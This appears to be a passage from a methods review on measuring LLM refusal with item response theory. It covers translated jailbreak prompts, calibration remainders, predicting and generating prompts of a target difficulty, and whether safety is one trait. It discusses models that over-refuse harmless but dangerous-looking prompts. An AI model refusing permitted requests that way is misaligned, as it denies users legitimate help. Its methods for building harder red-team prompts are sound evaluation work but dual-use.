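To test the formula, the researchers hid a random fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe response has a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.888 without the remainder and 0.940 with it, which closes almost half of the gap to a perfect score.

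Seed difficulty and language effects explain much of the difficulty of the translated prompts, but not all of it. The remainders are reproducible, since estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.904. Language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variance in these remainders. Estimation error can account for perhaps a tenth of the variance, and most of the rest is specific to particular prompts in particular languages.

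These differences are large enough to matter. At the average discrimination of 2.7, a remainder of 0.46 lowers a configuration's chance of responding safely from 95% to 84%. The typical remainder is also about two-thirds of the standard deviation of θ across the 61 configurations, which is about 0.70. In the children's analogies test that Geerlings and colleagues analysed, the typical gap between two clones was about one-third of a standard deviation. By this rough comparison, translated safety prompts differ from their originals about twice as much as those clones differed from each other.

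Part of the remainder may come from the English prompt. Because the English version serves as the zero point, any quirk in it affects the remainders of all nine translations. If developers had trained their models on the English text of a request, the models might refuse it unusually firmly, and every translation would then look harder than expected. The results fit this idea. The strongest common pattern in the remainders affected all nine languages about equally, and the two strongest patterns together explained 53% of the variance. A prompt's remainder in eight languages would therefore probably help predict its remainder in the ninth, even though its topic would not.

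The choice of reference language also affects which prompts stand out. The researchers refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference and listed the 100 highest remainders each time. On average, two lists shared a little over half their entries. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but no single list is definitive.

Simpler measures of disagreement between translations can exaggerate the problem. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models 500 prompts that native speakers had translated into 12 South Asian languages. A model's responses received the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. But the automatic judge assigned one of four labels and agreed only moderately with people. If each label had a 16% chance of differing at random from the prompt's usual one, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The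 MultiJail calibration is stronger evidence because it has ten responses per configuration and a check on whether the differences recur.

Translation also affects individual questions differently in tests that don't measure refusal. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared each translated item with its English original after allowing for the language's overall effect. On average, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the general-knowledge questions had significantly changed in difficulty. Some of the prompt-specific effects in translated safety prompts may therefore reflect what models understand rather than how cautious they are.

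### Mistranslations among the outliers

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the translations of all 315 prompts into their languages. They judged 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. This rate of problems is high for a set that native speakers had translated, and Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate above 97% in their own checks.

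Translation quality explains little of the remainder overall. Automatic quality scores accounted for about 1% of its variance, and its correlation with the native speakers' ratings was close to zero. But the remainder averaged 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones, and some of the most extreme values came from poor translations. In the Bengali version of a request about stealing a car, the key verb had become "warm", and the remainder was 8.2. Another Bengali prompt asked about selling medicine where the English asked about illegal drugs, and its remainder was 5.2. Models answered these prompts because the harmful request had partly or wholly disappeared. As with Moshood and colleagues' paraphrases, broken variants looked like the hardest ones.

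The car request also shows how one prompt can distort a general finding. The researchers report that high remainders cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. The 18 theft entries among the 100 highest remainders average 4.0. At least seven of them are translations of the car request, whose English wording is an idiom that may have no close equivalent in other languages. Without those seven, the theft average falls to about 2.1, near the bottom of the list of categories.

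Some good translations also had extreme remainders. Native speakers examined 30 of them and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12, such as a reference to an American identity number that means little elsewhere. We don't know how often they would have found such gaps in prompts with small remainders, so the gaps are only a plausible explanation for the extreme ones.

The English originals have faults too. When GPT-5.2 rated how harmful the prompts looked, it put 45 of the 315 in the two most harmless categories. One of those 45 prompts asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

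### Models that are least safe in English

Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023 and found that fewer than 1% of responses to the English prompts were unsafe. In the other nine languages, the average was 10% for ChatGPT and 6% for GPT-4. A tester at the time might have concluded that translation makes prompts harder, especially translation into languages with little text online.

In the 2026 data, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. For xAI's Grok models without step-by-step reasoning, 35% of responses to English prompts were unsafe, compared with 19% in Bengali. To check whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali prompts, the researchers excluded responses that showed misunderstanding, which changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

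People wrote the MultiJail prompts in English, so the prompts may work best in that language. The researchers found the same reversal on a second set of prompts, XSafety, which they also describe as English-authored. But in *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) explain that they built XSafety mainly from Chinese prompts, using Google Translate and two rounds of professional proofreading. Most of its English prompts are therefore translations, so original English wording can't explain the reversal on them. This makes the replication more convincing than the researchers suggest.

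But the reversal is far from universal. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores in English with averages over four languages. Among the 12 models below the ceiling, the four-language average was 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, while two DeepSeek models rose by 0.03 and Grok 4.3 didn't change. These figures understate the gaps, because the four-language average includes English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relies on human judgments, also found slightly weaker safeguards outside English, with differences between types of harm. As with Zhou and colleagues' Chinese translations, no single correction for a language would suit every model.

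### Predicting a new family or a new language

The 61 configurations are in effect only 16 test-takers, of which six are versions of Google's Gemini and four are versions of Grok. Changing a model's temperature moved its θ by about 0.04 on average, whereas different models with similar raw scores were about 0.47 apart. Refitting with one configuration per model hardly changed the ranking of models, and 6 of the 16 were least safe in English. This mainly shows that the extra temperatures did no harm. As with Paquin and Jain's random halves, the high correlation between halves of the data doesn't show that another developer's models would have the same remainders.

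Hiding a random fifth of the data was also an easy test, since the item response model could learn from data on the same language model at other temperatures. The researchers ran two harder tests, hiding all the data from either one family of language models or one language. The table compares the item response model's AUC with those of two simple lookups.

| Predictor | Random fifth hidden | One family hidden | One language hidden |
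|---|---|---|---|
| Safe rate of the configuration | 0.701 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| Safe rate of the prompt in that language | 0.894 | 0.863 | 0.500 |
| Item response model without the remainder | 0.887 | 0.807 | 0.875 |
| Full item response model | 0.939 | 0.834 | 0.875 |

(The random-test figures differ slightly from those above because they are averages over five rounds.)

When a family was hidden, the remainder improved predictions in every case, so it carries over to other developers to some extent. The average gain was 0.027, about half the gain in the random test. But the full model did worse than simply looking up how often the other families responded safely to the same prompt in the same language. The researchers say this is because the model can't place a new family on the scale without any of its responses. That can't be the whole reason, because the lookup has no information about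 the new family's caution either. The anchors and the horseshoe prior may also have removed real differences between prompts that the raw rates kept. A tester predicting which of these 3,150 prompts a new developer's models will fail on has little reason to prefer the item response model.

When the researchers hid a whole language, the model clearly outperformed the best lookup, 0.875 to 0.701, but the baselines were weak. The lookup by prompt and language had no data for the hidden language, so it fell to chance. The researchers didn't include the obvious alternative, which is each prompt's average safe rate in the other nine languages. The full model did no better than the version without the remainder, because it had no responses from which to estimate remainders in the hidden language. Its success there comes from the configurations' traits and the difficulty of the seeds.

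## Predicting the difficulty of a variant before any model answers it

No model has answered a newly generated variant, so there are no responses from which to estimate its difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes this cold-start problem in education, where an adaptive exam can't use a question until its difficulty is known, and finding the difficulty takes a slow and expensive trial on students.

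A tester with a new safety prompt can examine its text, its seed and the rule that produced it. The rule and the topic alone predict little of the prompt's difficulty, since language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variance in the MultiJail remainders. Sending the prompt to 80 models costs much less than testing students, but it shows the prompt to the models' developers, who may train on it. Sending every generated prompt is also wasteful if the tester wants to keep only 50 of 10,000.

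### Learning difficulty from the text

The oldest method is regression on coded features, as in Fischer's linear logistic test model. It works best when the features describe what makes a question demanding. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, cite a study that sorted 263 mathematics questions into three difficulty levels with 81% accuracy, using eight features that included the number of reasoning steps. Their own best text-based model reached 63% on reading and writing questions. The subjects differ, but Wang and colleagues suspect the hand-picked features also helped. Nobody has a tested list of features that predict difficulty for refusal.

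A newer method replaces the coded features with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, put the embedding directly into Rasch's formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))), with b = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆e₄₀₉₆

Here the e's are the 4,096 numbers that the model Llama 3 8B produces for a question, and the w's are weights that are the same for every question. The fit finds the weights that make the observed ones and zeros most probable, averaging over θ as in marginal maximum likelihood, without first estimating a separate difficulty for each question. Truong and colleagues call this amortized calibration because the tester collects responses once, to train the predictor. After that, predicting the difficulty of a new question takes only one pass through the embedding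 model.

They used 22 datasets from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, with 172 language models and 217,268 questions. Most of the datasets test abilities such as mathematics or reading. One is AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, for which they had 5,236 questions and 41 models. Two others cover social bias and detecting toxic comments, but neither tests whether a model refuses a harmful request.

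Truong and colleagues trained one predictor for each dataset and another for all of them together, with a short description of the dataset placed before each question. Across the datasets, for both training and held-out data, the predicted difficulties explained the models' responses about as well as difficulties from ordinary calibration did, and gave similar θ values. Results were similar with embeddings from a different language model.

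These results are encouraging for estimating θ, because errors in individual difficulties partly cancel out over many questions. They are weaker evidence that the predicted difficulty of any one question is accurate. The AIR-Bench predictor has 4,096 weights and at most 5,236 questions to learn from, so good agreement on the training questions is very weak evidence that it will work on new ones. On the held-out questions, a predictor could do well by learning which kinds of request models usually refuse, even if it couldn't distinguish between two wordings of the same request.

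### Generating a prompt of a requested difficulty

Truong and colleagues then used the predictor to train a question generator. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the existing questions, giving it the dataset's description and each question's predicted difficulty as input. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the generator received a target difficulty, wrote a question, and earned a higher reward the closer the question's predicted difficulty was to the target:

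reward = −|predicted difficulty − target difficulty|

For each question, the generator writes 64 candidates and the program keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is nearest to the target. The average gap from the target was 0.12 on the training set and 0.15 on the test set, almost ten times smaller than with fine-tuning alone.

That gap is between the requested difficulty and the *predicted* one. The same predictor was used to compute the reward, choose among the candidates and score the result, so the 0.15 does not reflect any systematic error in its predictions. Searching over candidates also makes a small gap easy to achieve. If 64 questions were generated without using the target, and their predicted difficulties were centred on it with a standard deviation of 1, the nearest would typically be only 0.02 away.

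To check the generated questions against real responses, Truong and colleagues made two sets of 1,000 AIR-Bench questions, one with a Llama generator and one with a Mistral generator. They sent these and the original questions to 35 models, had GPT-4 judge the responses, and calibrated all the questions together. They report how well the models' θ values agree across question sets, but not how well each question's measured difficulty matches the requested difficulty. For the 27 models used in the calibration, θ from the original questions correlated at 0.96 with θ from the original and generated questions combined. Much of that agreement is automatic, since both estimates use the original questions. For the other eight models, θ from the original questions correlated at 0.81 with θ from the generated ones. With only eight models, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.25 to 0.96.

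The generated questions therefore seem to measure something similar to the originals, but we don't know how closely their measured difficulty matches the difficulty requested. Somebody could check this by using the responses to the 2,000 generated questions to plot measured difficulty against requested difficulty.

Generators that take a verbal difficulty label also lack evidence from responses. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, generated 9,074 English questions for American schools, each labelled easy, medium or hard. An automated evaluator passed 97.8% of them, but three other automatic judges agreed only weakly with its verdicts, and no student had answered any of the questions. Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation*, define eight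 difficulty levels by features such as vocabulary and sentence length. Their system revises each question until it has the right features, and succeeds about 92% of the time. A language model and human experts then judged whether the higher levels were harder, without student responses. Because a "hard" label records only what the tester asked for, responses are needed to show whether the prompt is hard.

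### What text adds on an English exam

The language-learning company Duolingo compared predictions with real answers in *AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Mulcaire and colleagues, 2024), which studied two types of question from the practice version of its English test. One asks whether a string of letters is a real word, and the other asks the test-taker to complete a partly hidden word in a sentence. The features include word frequency, common letter combinations and, for the second type, an embedding of the sentence.

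AutoIRT first trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict whether an answer will be correct from θ and the question's features. It then fits a logistic curve to those predictions for each question, draws new θ values using the curves, and repeats. Sharpnack and colleagues compared AutoIRT with an ordinary item response model that ignores the text and with BERT-IRT, an earlier method that adds text features to such a model. They treated half the questions as new and gave each method 0, 20, 40 or 80 responses per new question. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates for the real-word questions.

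| Responses per new question | No text | BERT-IRT | AutoIRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The correlation of 0.72 in the first row looks surprisingly high for a method that had neither text nor responses to work with. Sharpnack and colleagues explain that the test chooses questions to suit each person, so different questions reach people of different ability. The correlation is therefore usually positive even if every question is assumed to be equally difficult. Using the text raised it only from 0.72 to about 0.8, so the 0.8 alone overstates how much the text helped.

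With 20 responses per question, AutoIRT did better than the ordinary model with 40. But AutoIRT also allows for guessing and estimates θ differently, so BERT-IRT is the fairer comparison. BERT-IRT with 20 responses did slightly worse than the ordinary model with 40, so adding the text helped somewhat less than adding 20 responses. With 80 responses, the text made little difference.

A predictor's accuracy depends heavily on the number of calibrated questions it is trained on. In a simulation by Sharpnack and colleagues with 10,000 test sessions, the correlation for unseen questions rose from 0.58 to 0.83 when the training set grew from 400 questions to 1,600. The 5,067 safety prompts that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated would be a reasonable start for predicting refusal. A set of 200 prompts from 20 seeds would be much less useful than a set of 200 different requests, because it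 contains only 20.

### Asking a language model for the difficulty

The simplest method is to show a language model the question and ask how hard it is. Wang and colleagues tried this on 1,443 questions from an American college-admission test, each officially rated easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with the official ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 217 questions set aside for testing, GPT-4.1 scored 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on the other questions, scored 0.625, and a classifier using linguistic features scored 0.549. These differences are small given so few test questions. GPT-4.1's score fell to 0.447 when they raised the temperature from 0 to 1.

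GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison, reached only 0.197. It rated 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones as easy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a curse of knowledge, in which a capable model fails to predict what students would struggle with. But its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the official levels, so they preserved some of the order even though nearly all were too low. Shifting the ratings upwards could recover part of the information.

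Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found the same bias on the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They asked ten language models to rate 1,031 questions from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with official difficulties from an item response model. All ten underestimated difficulty on average, o3 by about 3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rank correlation with the official difficulties, at 0.37. Guessing the average difficulty for every question would have given a typical error of 1.19 points, lower than any model's. A small Llama model came closest, with an error of 1.40, but its ratings barely distinguished hard questions from easy ones.

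Correcting the bias would help less on this exam. If the ordinary correlation is also about 0.37, the best straight-line correction would reduce the typical error from 1.19 points to about 1.11, which would help little when a tester needs the difficulty of a particular prompt.

Refusal ratings might have a similar bias if a very cautious model rates every harmful request as easy to refuse. The tester would need some calibrated prompts to check for this.

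### Simulated test-takers

A language model can also answer the questions in place of students, and the tester then fits an item response model to the simulated answers. Language models tend to simulate students poorly because their answers are too accurate and too uniform. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a test of 15 fraction problems that 536 children had taken. When asked 536 times for a typical student's answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only 5 different sets, whereas the children had given 267.

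They then described a student in each prompt, stating which of five skills, such as simplifying fractions, the student had mastered. With skills assigned at random, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 133 different sets of answers. For Gemini 3.0 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, the rank correlation between simulated and real difficulties rose from 0.24 to 0.86. It reached 0.90 when the skill combinations matched their frequencies among the real children, but a tester wouldn't have that data for a new test. The correlation rose for six of the eight model configurations and fell for both Qwen models. With only 15 problems, the 95% interval for the 0.86 correlation runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.95.

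Safety testers have an advantage in predicting difficulty because their test-takers are already language models. They can run a new prompt on open models on their own computers, without asking a model to role-play a test-taker or showing the prompt to another developer. This is strictly a small calibration, but it also predicts the prompt's difficulty for models that haven't seen it. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how similar those models are to the open ones.

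### What a prediction is worth

We can express the value of a prediction as a number of responses. Suppose the difficulties in a pool of prompts have a standard deviation of 1.2, and a predictor explains half of their variance (R² = 0.5). The standard deviation of what remains is

1.2 × √(1 − 0.5) = 0.85

If each model's response provides an average information of 0.2, seven responses give a standard error of 1/√(7 × 0.2), which is also 0.85. The prediction is therefore about as informative as seven model responses. But a tester who knows only the average and spread of the pool already has the equivalent of about 3.5 responses, so the text provides only half of the prediction's information.

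The next table combines the prediction with real responses, by adding the information from each source.

| Responses to the prompt | Uncertainty without the prediction | Uncertainty with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Prediction helps most with prompts that a tester will use only once or hasn't tried yet. Once a prompt has 80 responses, the prediction makes almost no difference. Prediction is also more useful for prompts that nearly every model refuses, because each response to them provides less information. When the average information per response is 0.05, the same prediction is equivalent to 28 responses.

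An uncertainty of 0.85 is large for one prompt but may be acceptable for a whole test. As with uncalibrated clones, independent errors partly cancel out. Over 25 prompts, they contribute a standard error of 0.85/√25, or 0.17, to the estimate of a model's θ, compared with about 0.45 from the randomness of the responses. But the errors may not be independent. If the predictor underestimates the difficulty of every hypothetical question by 0.5, a test made up of such questions will underestimate the model's θ by 0.5, however many prompts it contains.

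### Telling siblings apart

An R² of 0.5 across a pool of prompts does not measure how well a predictor separates variants of the same seed. In the example above, the total variance is 1.2², or 1.44. If 1.08 of this lies between family means and 0.36 within families, siblings have a standard deviation of 0.6. A predictor that explained two-thirds of the variance between families and none of the variance within them would have an R² of exactly 0.5. Its predictions would leave an uncertainty of 0.85, whereas a tester who had already calibrated the family could ignore the text and use the family mean, with an uncertainty of 0.6.

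Embeddings may be poorly suited to this finer task. Paraphrases that pass a similarity filter have similar embeddings by design, so a predictor that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding will tend to give them similar difficulties. If translation into Thai changed every embedding in about the same way, the predictor would add about the same amount to every seed's difficulty. The MultiJail calibration showed that adding a fixed amount per language isn't enough.

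The best evidence on siblings comes from physics exams. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, used a language model and human review to create 29 banks of problems. Problems in the same bank are siblings that test the same physics with different stories and numbers. More than 220 students took exams that drew on 20 of the banks, and each student got a random problem from each bank on the exam. Seventeen open language models also answered every problem in 20 banks, 13 of which were among those used on the exams.

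For each of those 13 banks, Liu and colleagues correlated the models' success rates on the variants with the students'. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.54 and averaged 0.11. The models saw only text, which put them at a disadvantage in banks with essential diagrams. In the eight banks without images, the average correlation was 0.16. Across those eight banks, the models' average success rate per bank correlated with the students' at about 0.52. Eight banks are too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this higher correlation if families of variants are easier to rank than the variants within a family.

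The student data also have too few answers per variant to test sibling predictions properly. A bank with 24 variants and 240 students has about ten answers per variant. With so few answers and an average success rate of 71%, chance alone would give the variants' success rates a standard deviation of 0.14. The observed standard deviation within banks averaged 0.154, so most of the apparent differences between siblings were probably noise, and even a perfect predictor would have correlated only weakly with them.

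The simulated answers were more useful for finding individual faults. Statistical tests on the student data marked three of the 13 banks as uneven in difficulty. The models' answers identified two of those three and wrongly flagged two others. In one uneven bank, the models did unusually badly on six problems, three of which were also the hardest for students. One of the six described a boat coasting through water until a net stops it. Liu and colleagues read Qwen3-32B's answers and found that they left out the water's drag on the boat while the net stretches. Two more of the six were ambiguous, and students had asked the instructor about one of them during the exam. In a second uneven bank, three problems that were exceptionally hard for students were among the four hardest for the models, and all three had nearly the same geometry.

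Safety testers could copy this procedure by running a family of variants on a few open models and reading the ones that stand out. Some would be harder, while others would have lost their harmful intent.

No published study appears to measure how well any method predicts differences in refusal difficulty between variants of the same request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) comes close. In its experiment, a model predicts whether it will refuse a request and then receives that request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests each have two paraphrases, so the data could show whether the predictions change when rewording a request changes whether the model refuses. But a model's forecast of its own behaviour doesn't estimate difficulty, which concerns how models in general respond.

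### A test for refusal

A proper test needs families of variants that many models have answered, as in the 200-prompt design described earlier, but with several hundred seeds. How the data is split matters most, because in a random split most held-out variants would have siblings in the training set, and a predictor could score well just by recognising the family.

The tester should first hold out whole seeds, with all their variants. To isolate the differences between siblings, the tester then subtracts each family's mean from both the predicted and the measured difficulties and compares the remainders. The baseline to beat predicts the family mean for every sibling.

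The next step is to hold out a whole perturbation, such as every Thai translation, and predict the difficulty of those variants from the others. The baseline is again the family mean, computed from the remaining variants. A predictor that can't beat this baseline adds nothing for a tester who has already calibrated the seed's other variants. A predictor that works on new seeds but not on new perturbations would still help testers apply a fixed set of perturbation rules to new requests.

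Errors in the measured difficulties limit how closely any predictor can correlate with them. If the true difficulties of siblings have a standard deviation of 0.6 and 80 models give each measured difficulty a standard error of 0.25, a perfect predictor would correlate with the measured difficulties at about 0.92. With 20 models the limit would be about 0.77. The tester should compare a correlation of 0.5 with these limits rather than with 1.

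Somebody also has to read the variants before the test and remove any that have lost their harmful intent. Otherwise a predictor could score well just by recognising harmless requests, which look like the hardest prompts, and might still be unable to tell which of two harmful wordings is harder to refuse.

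## Whether refusal can be treated as one dimension

Every difficulty so far, measured or predicted, has been one number on one scale. That only works if prompts that are hard for one model are broadly hard for the others too. Several teams have looked for separate traits in large sets of responses to safety prompts, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the source of the MultiJail calibration, calls safety "primarily unidimensional". *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues) concludes that HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, doesn't measure a single attribute. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tests the teams used and the prompts they included.

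### Ways of counting traits

The simplest test uses the correlations between models' responses to different prompts. The matrix of these correlations has one eigenvalue per prompt, and each eigenvalue measures the variation along one independent direction. If a single trait underlies all the responses, one eigenvalue is large and the others are small. Zhang and colleagues follow a common rule and fit one overall trait only if the largest eigenvalue is more than three times the second largest.

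This rule is more lenient than it sounds. Suppose half of a large set of prompts measure one trait, the other half measure another, and the two traits have a correlation of φ across models. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is then at most about

(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

We can also measure how much the second trait matters. If both traits are in standard deviation units, the gap between a model's positions on the two traits has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − φ)).

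| Correlation φ between the traits | Eigenvalue ratio | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 4.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.32 |

Two traits with a correlation of 0.8 easily satisfy the rule. Yet the typical gap of 0.63 is twice the standard error of the 20-prompt test described earlier. A tester who gave one kind of prompt to one model and the other kind to a second model could therefore get a badly misleading comparison. A small group of odd prompts is even easier to miss. If 90 prompts measure one trait and 10 measure an unrelated one, and prompts within each group correlate at 0.3, the ratio is still about 7.5.

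Parallel analysis compares each eigenvalue with those at the same rank in many random tables of the same size, and keeps it only if it exceeds 95% of them. This matters when there are few models, because many prompts then correlate by chance. If 81 models answered 398 prompts at random, the first eigenvalue would be about 10.

Fit indices measure how well a given number of traits reproduces the observed correlations. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the number of free parameters in the statistical model. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the statistical model fits than one with no correlations. Analysts usually want an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI above 0.95. These thresholds come from tests on people, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*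 that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing.

A good fit can also be misleading. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted six structures to the results of more than 4,000 models on six capability benchmarks. The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA, 0.04, but its AUC for held-out answers was only 0.77. A structure with a single general trait had a slightly worse RMSEA, 0.06, but predicted held-out answers better, with an AUC of 0.90.

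Predicting responses withheld from fitting is the most convincing test. Extra traits nearly always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them, but they improve predictions only if they describe a pattern that recurs. The usual measure is log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the response that occurred. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.69.

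### The case for one trait

Zhang and colleagues found that the first eigenvalue in the MultiJail data was 7.37 times the second. The data also scored 0.942 on the Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure of sampling adequacy, which rises towards 1 when many prompts share their correlations. This score means the data suit factor analysis, which looks for a few traits that explain many correlations. It doesn't show how many traits there are, since two broad traits would also produce a high score.

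The ratio rules out two unrelated traits that each govern responses to half the prompts, but by the formula above, two traits with a correlation of 0.76 would produce the same ratio. A further check by Zhang and colleagues suggests that harm categories, at least, don't form strong traits of their own. After they removed the effect of θ, responses to prompts in the same category had an average correlation of 0.027, compared with 0.004 for prompts in different categories.

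Another of their results fits a single trait less well. They ranked the 18 harm categories by difficulty for each of the 61 configurations and measured how closely the rankings agreed. Their figure implies an average rank correlation of only 0.46 between two configurations, even though some pairs are the same model at different temperatures. Chance explains little of this disagreement, because each configuration answered every prompt 100 times across the ten languages. Some disagreement would occur even with one trait, because most categories have safe rates between 87% and 95% and response curves can cross. Still, models seem to differ in which kinds of harm they handle worst, and a single trait can't fully represent that.

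On XSafety, the ratio was 3.31 and the sampling adequacy 0.897. Zhang and colleagues call one trait borderline there.

### Direct requests, scenarios and song lyrics

Stewart and colleagues used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests, but models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of them, which left too little variation to analyse. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%.

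Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. Of these prompts, 199 are direct requests, 99 place a request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this five times. The table gives the average log-loss.

| Statistical model | Traits | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
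| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| 1PL | 1 | 0.330 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
| 2PL, free to link any prompt to any trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282–0.287 |
| 1PL, one trait for each kind of prompt | 3 | 0.263 |
| 2PL, one trait for each kind of prompt | 3 | 0.258 |
| 2PL, one trait for each harm topic | 7 | 0.255 |

The 0.470 in the first row is not a fair measure of a single-trait model. The reported AIC values imply that the 2PL's log-loss on the training data was about 0.47, compared with 0.31 for the 1PL, which is a special case of the 2PL. Overfitting would have lowered the 2PL's training loss, so the fitting procedure must have failed. Stewart and colleagues treat the 3PL as the strongest single-trait model. The improvement from 0.322 to 0.258 occurred in all five rounds, and the 1PL improved by a similar amount.

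A single trait describes these responses fairly well, but three describe them clearly better. The typical probability given to the correct outcome rose from 72% with one trait to 77% with three. Predicting from the overall pass rate alone would give a log-loss of about 0.63. Relative to that baseline, one trait, together with a difficulty for each prompt, provides about five-sixths of the improvement that three traits provide.

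Copyright prompts account for much of the difference. Models' positions on them correlated at 0.45 with their positions on direct requests and 0.60 with their positions on contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it during training. A model that garbles the lyrics would then appear cautious even though it had not refused.

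Without the copyright prompts, the one-trait model had a log-loss of 0.293 and the two-trait model had 0.278, which is equivalent to a rise from about 75% to 76% in the geometric mean probability assigned to the actual outcomes. The two-trait model did better in all five rounds, but the one-trait model was again the 2PL. If the 2PL again fitted poorly, even if less so than before, the true gap is smaller still.

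Direct and contextual prompts correlated at 0.785. This is close to the 0.76 that would produce the MultiJail ratio, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The correlation also matters for generated variants, because placing a direct request inside a long scenario might change which trait the prompt measures, and no correction to its difficulty could account for that. A family with every seed in both direct and contextual form could test this, but HarmBench can't because its contextual prompts aren't rewrites of its direct ones.

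### Eight benchmarks and the price of strictness

To look for traits that span benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the 134 models with complete data and estimated a separate θ for each model on each of their eight benchmarks. They then ran a factor analysis on the correlations between these θ values. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The CFI passed 0.95 only with three factors. The RMSEA was 0.32 with one factor and stayed above the conventional limit even when more were added. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two.

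They also fitted the individual responses directly and predicted the responses of models they had left out entirely. Converted to log-loss per response, the results are 0.416 with one trait, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four. They regard the conclusion that there are at least two traits as robust, and they use three to describe the data.

They name the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The contextual harm factor may reflect how the benchmarks are scored more than how models behave. It consists of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the health benchmark Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks scored by matching set phrases. All four benchmarks in the strictness factor use a language model as judge. The three-factor structure is also hard to test, because it uses 21 free values to describe only 28 correlations.

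The strictness factor is more convincing. Models' positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so a single scale for harmful requests seems reasonable. Both correlated negatively, at −0.67 to −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

Averaging the three scores cancels part of the shared signal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce the models' ranking on this average with 25 well-chosen prompts, and the rank correlation was 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing a harmless request counted as a point, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed score gives a cleaner scale, but it measures strictness, so a model that refused every message would rank first.

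The trade-off reflects how developers have trained models so far, and different training can weaken it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* compares two training methods that made a model equally safe on HarmBench. With one method, the model refused almost every harmless prompt in a 2026 comparison; with the other, it refused 66%, up from 53% before training. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), removing explicit refusal statements from the training examples reduced false refusals, with no consistent loss of safety on four jailbreak benchmarks. A tester therefore can't infer how often a new model will refuse harmless prompts from its score on harmful ones.

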